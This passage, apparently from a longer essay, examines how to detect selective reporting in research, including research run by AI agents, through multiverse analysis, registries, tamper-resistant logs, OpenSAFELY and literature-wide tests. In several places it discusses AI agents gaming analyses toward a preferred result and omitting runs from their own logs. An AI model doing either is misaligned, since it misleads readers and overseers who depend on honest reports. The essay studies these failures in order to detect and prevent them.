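- **During the analysis.** The agent either chooses its specification, or a program runs one fixed in advance.
- **Write-up.** The agent either writes the paper freely, or a program inserts the numbers and applies a fixed rule for the verdict.

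Together they give eight versions of the experiment. Comparing the false claims across versions would show how much harm each kind of freedom does.

Researchers need all eight versions because the stages can substitute for one another. Suppose an agent can produce a significant result either by searching among questions or by searching among specifications. Closing one of these stages would barely reduce the number of false claims, because the agent could still use the other, but closing both would reduce it a great deal. Researchers who closed them one after the other would credit nearly all the improvement to the stage they closed last. With all eight versions, researchers can average each stage's contribution over every possible order of closing the stages.

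To tell gaming from error, researchers could give half the agents a reason to want a positive result and the other half a reason to avoid one, as Allen and Peterson did. Careless mistakes should be about equally common in both directions. If mistakes tended to favor the result each group preferred, that would be evidence of gaming, whether or not the agents' logs recorded it. A third group with neutral instructions would show what happens without pressure.

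About 290 projects per version, or 2,320 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-claim rates of 20% and 30%. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a short survey analysis, the total cost would be about $3,900. Full research papers would take far longer. Lee and colleagues' submissions averaged about 14 hours each, so 2,320 of them would take roughly 33,000 hours of agent time.

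The resulting percentages would apply only to the agents and instructions tested. Claude Code and Codex responded very differently to the same request for supporting results, so one figure for all agents would mean little.

Operators would need a separate test. Researchers could ask people acting as operators to each choose one paper to release from a batch of the experiment's finished papers, then compare how often the chosen papers are false with how often randomly drawn ones are. Some of these people should have a reason to prefer an impressive result, as a company choosing a paper to promote its own system would.

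## What records would show what was tried and dropped?

Other records can show some of what a complete multiverse analysis misses. A registry may hold a dated plan, an agent's software may have saved every run, and the cloud provider will have billing records. How much a reader can trust these records depends on who keeps them and what they could leave out.

### A wider multiverse

The sleep team could expand its multiverse by running its 36 specifications for all four outcomes in all four countries, which would give 576 estimates. If the link appears only in the published pairing of outcome and country, about 47 of the estimates (8%) will be significant in the predicted direction, compared with 92% in the published article. But even if late bedtimes affected absence in all four countries and had no other effect, the overall figure would be only about 25%, so the team should also report each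 pairing separately.

In *Improving Transparency*, the thesis version of a 2019 study with Andrew Przybylski, Orben ran specification curves on three surveys, two American and one British, covering 355,358 teenagers. The surveys included many measures of well-being, from self-esteem to suicidal thoughts. Orben also compared technology use with other activities, such as sleeping and eating breakfast. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

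A multiverse this wide can be too large to run in full. According to Scientific American, the two researchers found more than 600 million possible ways to analyse the three datasets. Running them all at one second each would take about 167,000 hours of processor time.

Orben says the three surveys were suitable because they all measured well-being and technology use, and other researchers had already used them to study the subject. The American surveys were the basis of a paper that Orben had criticised in a blog post, and Orben added the British one for its quality. These reasons are sensible, but a reader can't tell from them whether anyone had looked at a fourth survey. The team that later found a stronger association for girls added no data but examined social media separately from other screen use.

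Researchers have to limit what even a very wide multiverse includes, and they may choose the limits after seeing the results. This is harder to do if the limits follow a rule that outsiders can apply. For example, if a team promises to use every survey in a national archive that covers both bedtime and absence, a reader can search the archive and notice a missing one. The reader would still not see abandoned projects.

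### Registering projects before they start

To find abandoned projects, readers need a list of projects that researchers made before they had results. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry, has provided one for medicine since 2000 and now contains more than half a million studies. Readers can search a registry for projects with no published results, as Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues did in economics.

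In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

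Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) report in *Preregistration in practice* that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The gap suggests that many null results are missing from ordinary papers, but there are other possible explanations.

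Registered Reports may support their hypotheses less often than ordinary papers partly because many repeat earlier studies, often ones whose findings somebody doubts. *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019), an earlier count, found that 42 of 68 Registered Reports contained a replication, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the 26 Registered Reports with only original research, 54% supported their hypothesis. Leaving out the replications removes only about a fifth of the gap in positive results between Registered Reports and ordinary papers, although 26 papers are too few for a precise estimate.

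Researchers may also choose the registered format for ideas they think unlikely to work. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers from a parapsychology journal, partly checks for this by comparing papers within one field. Among the papers with registered plans, 8.4% of statistical tests were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. The gap remained after the analysis allowed for whether a paper tested the existence of paranormal abilities. If no such abilities exist, about 5% of tests should be significant, and the registered papers' rate is consistent with that.

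Van den Akker and colleagues point out that Scheel, Schijen and Lakens counted partial support as positive and looked only at each paper's first hypothesis. These choices probably raised the 96% figure, but they applied to both groups, so they cannot easily explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

Ordinary preregistration comes without a promise of publication, and the evidence for it is weaker. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

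The comparison covered only published studies, so it could not include any that researchers registered and then abandoned after a null result. Preregistration exposes such a study only if the plan becomes public and somebody looks for the missing paper. Researchers have one less common reason to abandon a study if a journal has already promised to publish it.

Registered Reports make researchers wait for a review before they can start, but reduce the risk of rejection later. At the journal *Cortex*, editors rejected 10% of Registered Reports at the planning stage and none after the results came in, according to *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*. They rejected about 90% of ordinary articles. Even simple preregistration is still uncommon in some fields. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found it in 10% of 2,006 sports-science articles.

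Selection can still happen before a researcher submits the preregistration plan, through unreported pilot studies or earlier looks at existing data. For this reason, Orben considered preregistration unworkable as a general solution for freely available datasets.

### Preregistration when an attempt costs a dollar

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost of experiments on AI models makes preregistration more necessary, because cost otherwise limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. This is a reply to some economists who have questioned whether preregistration is worthwhile when anyone can run another experiment in 30 seconds for about a dollar.

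Vaccaro's paper concerns experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. To show how much results can vary, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The test used 2,430 specifications, which combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers. The results ranged from the opposite of anchoring to an effect well above the usual human range. A paper reporting that three models all show anchoring would sound robust, but those three could have been picked from the 84 possible sets of three among the nine models.

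Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers record:

- the exact model versions, settings and full wording of the prompts
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding or repeating responses
- how many prompts and which models they tried in pilot work, and whether the results influenced the hypothesis
- every model and prompt they will use to check robustness, with a commitment to report all of them.

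Researchers who need to adjust a design midway can register the rule for doing so. For example, they can commit to using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

The pilot history is the most useful addition for exposing dropped attempts, but it depends on the researcher's honesty. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. That is plausible if someone could later obtain the model provider's usage records. Without those records, a researcher who tried 50 prompts but reported only five would face little risk of being caught.

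As with preregistering for a future model, a researcher can register many plans and report only one that succeeds. The reported plan will have a genuine early registration date and match the paper exactly. A registry can counter this by grouping the plans it publishes by researcher and requiring a short statement of what happened to each. A researcher who registers under several names could still keep some plans out of the group.

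To adapt the template to research agents, a registry would need to cover the operator's choices as well as the agent's. It would have to ask how many agents the operator will start on the question, what instructions they will get, and how the operator will decide which papers to release.

### Who keeps the log?

A plan records only what researchers intended to do, so a log is needed to show what they did. A useful entry gives a run's time, question, dataset, code version, metric and result, and who or what started it. Counting the attempts in the log gives a denominator for the reported results, but someone first has to decide what counts as an attempt. A run that crashed before producing a result need not count, because it gave the researcher nothing to select. Ten random seeds count as one attempt if the plan was to average them, but as ten if the plan was to keep the best.

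Most developers of research agents don't publish such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. With the code alone, a reader can repeat the reported analysis but can't tell how many others the agent tried first.

The agent can keep the log. This takes almost no extra work and can reveal discarded runs, metrics and datasets within a project. But an agent that leaves a run out of its paper, by mistake or on purpose, may also leave it out of the log. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, required files were missing or inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions.

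An operator can get a better record by having separate software log every command to a file the agent cannot edit. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was much more accurate with logs and code than with papers alone. When 40 agents start on the same task, the operator's log can also show all of them, even though no single agent knows about the other 39.

The operator can still withhold entire logs. One partial safeguard is for each entry to include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and for the operator to publish the latest fingerprint every day. If the operator later deletes an entry, the fingerprints will no longer match, but this doesn't reveal runs that the operator never logged.

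An independent party, such as the organisation that holds the data or rents out the processors, can catch some omissions from an operator's log. If the log accounts for 40 hours of processor time and the provider's bill is for 400, the reader knows that nine tenths of the computing was not logged, though the bill doesn't show what the agents were doing. An operator can still hide work by running it through a second provider.

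### A public record of code run on health data

OpenSAFELY, a platform built at the University of Oxford, provides a working example of an independent log. It lets researchers analyse the family doctors' records of more than 99% of England's population without seeing any individual record. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *OpenSAFELY*. Researchers write their code on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but none of the real relationships. They then submit the code to the platform, which runs it on the real data and returns only summary results.

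OpenSAFELY can log every run publicly because researchers can reach the data only through the platform. Nab and colleagues hope that this will discourage data dredging, the practice of testing many hypotheses on one dataset until one produces a finding. Researchers can keep their code private during development, but they must publish it when they share results, and no later than 12 months after first running any of it on real data. All 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers listed on PubMed in January 2024 had public code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical research papers generally.

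The platform also exposes abandoned projects. NHS England, which runs the health service and controls the data, approves each project. OpenSAFELY's *Projects* page lists the approved projects, numbered up to 205. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* documentation, researchers who retire a project should give their reasons and briefly report any results. The access agreement forbids them to use the service for anything outside the approved project, so they can't openly switch to an unrelated question.

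The number of missing papers is harder to determine. *OpenSAFELY in brief* (Bennett Institute, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the platform supported 181 projects and had produced more than a hundred completed outputs. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give the number of dropped studies, because some projects were still under way and one project can produce several papers.

If the sleep team had used a platform like this, its code from April would eventually show that it had also tested maths, reading and low mood. But the log would not include the results of those tests, and only project members can see released results until they get approval to publish them. Knowing the number of tests helps readers much less than seeing the results, as in the earlier example of one claim tested in four countries. Readers would also have to read the code to distinguish new analyses from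 bug fixes.

OpenSAFELY's public log doesn't record work done elsewhere. A team could search another database of family doctors' records, such as QResearch, for a promising link, then apply to OpenSAFELY to test only that link. The log would show a single, well-planned project. The result would not be independent confirmation, because nearly all the English patients in the other database are also in OpenSAFELY. The log also can't show what researchers do with released tables on their own computers, or which tables they emphasise.

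An independent log also costs money. NHS England introduced a charge of £25,000 per project in February 2026, when OpenSAFELY opened to research on topics other than COVID-19, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). Starting 20 projects to report one would therefore cost £500,000, which is a strong deterrent. The charge does much less to limit the number of analyses within a project.

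### Testing a whole literature

Where nobody kept records, statisticians can look for signs of selection in a group of published results. Three common methods use different signs.

A p-curve plots the significant p-values from many studies. If there is no effect and researchers report whatever falls below 0.05, the p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with a fifth of them below 0.01. If the effects are real and each study has a 60% chance of detecting its effect, about three fifths will be below 0.01. A flat curve therefore suggests that selection produced the findings.

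A p-curve can fail to reveal selective reporting when the search for a significant result was thorough. Suppose each team runs 50 independent tests of effects that don't exist and reports the one with the smallest p-value. About 43% of the significant results will then be below 0.01, so the curve will slope as if many of the effects were real. AI agents make such searches easy, which could make p-curves less reliable for detecting selective reporting.

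A funnel plot sets each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak results suggests that researchers left some out. The shortage can also have other causes, such as small studies giving a more intensive treatment. A funnel plot is of little use when 40 agents analyse the same survey, because their estimates will have similar precision and reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

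An excess-significance test compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' power. If 20 independent studies each have a 50% chance of detecting an effect, about ten should detect it. The chance that 18 or more do is about one in 5,000. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites such an excess in published psychotherapy trials. The calculation depends on the assumed size of the true effect, and a larger one would make 18 significant results less surprising.

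All three methods are easy to apply because they need only published numbers, but they can't identify which paper left something out. A reported p = 0.03 could come from the only test a team ran or from the best of 30. The p-values in a single multiverse can't substitute for p-values from many separate studies, because they all depend on the same data.

### Data that someone else chooses

New data can expose a false finding even when all records of the search are gone. The Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of psychology studies, 97% of which had originally reported significant results. As Vaccaro recounts, only 36% of the replications were significant, and their effects were on average about half the size of the original ones. Some replications may have failed by chance or because conditions differed, so the 36% figure doesn't measure how many of the original findings were true.

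It matters who chooses the new data. Orben, in *Improving Measurement*, used specification curves on Irish and American data to find promising links between technology use and well-being, then tested them in a third study with a preregistered plan. This is much stronger than only exploring one dataset, and it avoids the smaller samples that come from splitting one. But Orben chose all three studies, so readers still have to trust that there was no unreported fourth.

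Suppose bedtime and absence are linked in a quarter of countries, and a study in one of those countries has a 60% chance of confirming the link. An outsider who studies one country chosen at random will confirm the link about 16% of the time, including a few false positives. If the sleep team can try ten countries and report one, it will find at least one confirmation about 82% of the time. The random draw is the fairer test of a claim about teenagers in general.

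Likewise, someone other than the developers of a machine-learning method has to choose different benchmarks to reveal that the method's advantage is not general.

Collecting new data can take years, and some events, such as the suspension of a trading rule, may never happen again. Operators can also commission several confirmation tests and report only the one that succeeded. To prevent this, they can name the outside tester in advance and let the tester publish the result whatever it is.

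### Which remedy reaches which layer?

The table compares the remedies by what each one could show a reader about the selection behind a paper.

| Remedy | Other questions and metrics | Other datasets | Abandoned projects | When the list was written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider multiverse | Those it includes | Those it includes | No | No |
| Ordinary preregistration | Those in the plan | Those in the plan | If the plan becomes public | Yes, but weak for existing data |
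| Registered Report | Those in the plan | Those in the plan | If the journal discloses withdrawn plans | Yes, but weak for existing data |
| Agent's log | If the agent records them | If the agent records them | No | If nobody can alter the dates |
| Operator's log | On logged systems | On logged systems | If the operator releases every log | If nobody can alter the dates |
| Data holder's log | Those run on its data | No | Those that ran code on its data | Shows whether code ran first |
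| Tests of a literature | Signs of selection only | Signs of selection only | Signs of selection only | No |
| Independent confirmation | No, but exposes many flukes | No, but tests the claim more widely | No | No, but makes the date less important |

No row covers everything, but some work well together. A public registry can show projects that never reached the data holder's log, and the log can show analyses that were not in the registered plan. Independent confirmation protects against much of what both records miss.

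### Would full disclosure bury readers or discourage exploration?

Readers need a short summary as well as the full log, because an agent can produce more runs in a day than a reader could study in a year, and an operator could hide an awkward result among a million lines. The sleep team could write in its abstract, "We tested 16 pairings of outcome and country and report the strongest. We also abandoned two related projects." A one-page table could give the 16 results, and the team could archive the full log for anyone who wants to check the count, probably with the help of an AI system.

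The summary should group attempts by claim, because a total alone can mislead. A reader who saw only a total of 50 would judge a team too harshly if it had explored many different ideas and too leniently if it had kept retesting the same one.

Disclosure can also put honest researchers at a disadvantage. A team that reports all 300 of its tests looks worse than a rival that ran 300 and mentions one. If disclosure is voluntary, some researchers will explore less or report less. This is a good argument for automatic logs that cover everyone who uses a dataset, which would also show the rival's 300 tests.

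Vaccaro points out that preregistration allows any amount of exploration as long as researchers label it, while taking seriously the worry that strict rules could prevent unexpected discoveries. A surprising result is more convincing when researchers first report it as exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered study than when they present it as a prediction. Researchers who fear that a public log will give away their ideas can ask for a delay, which OpenSAFELY allows for up to 12 months. The number of runs can be public from the first day even if the code is released later.
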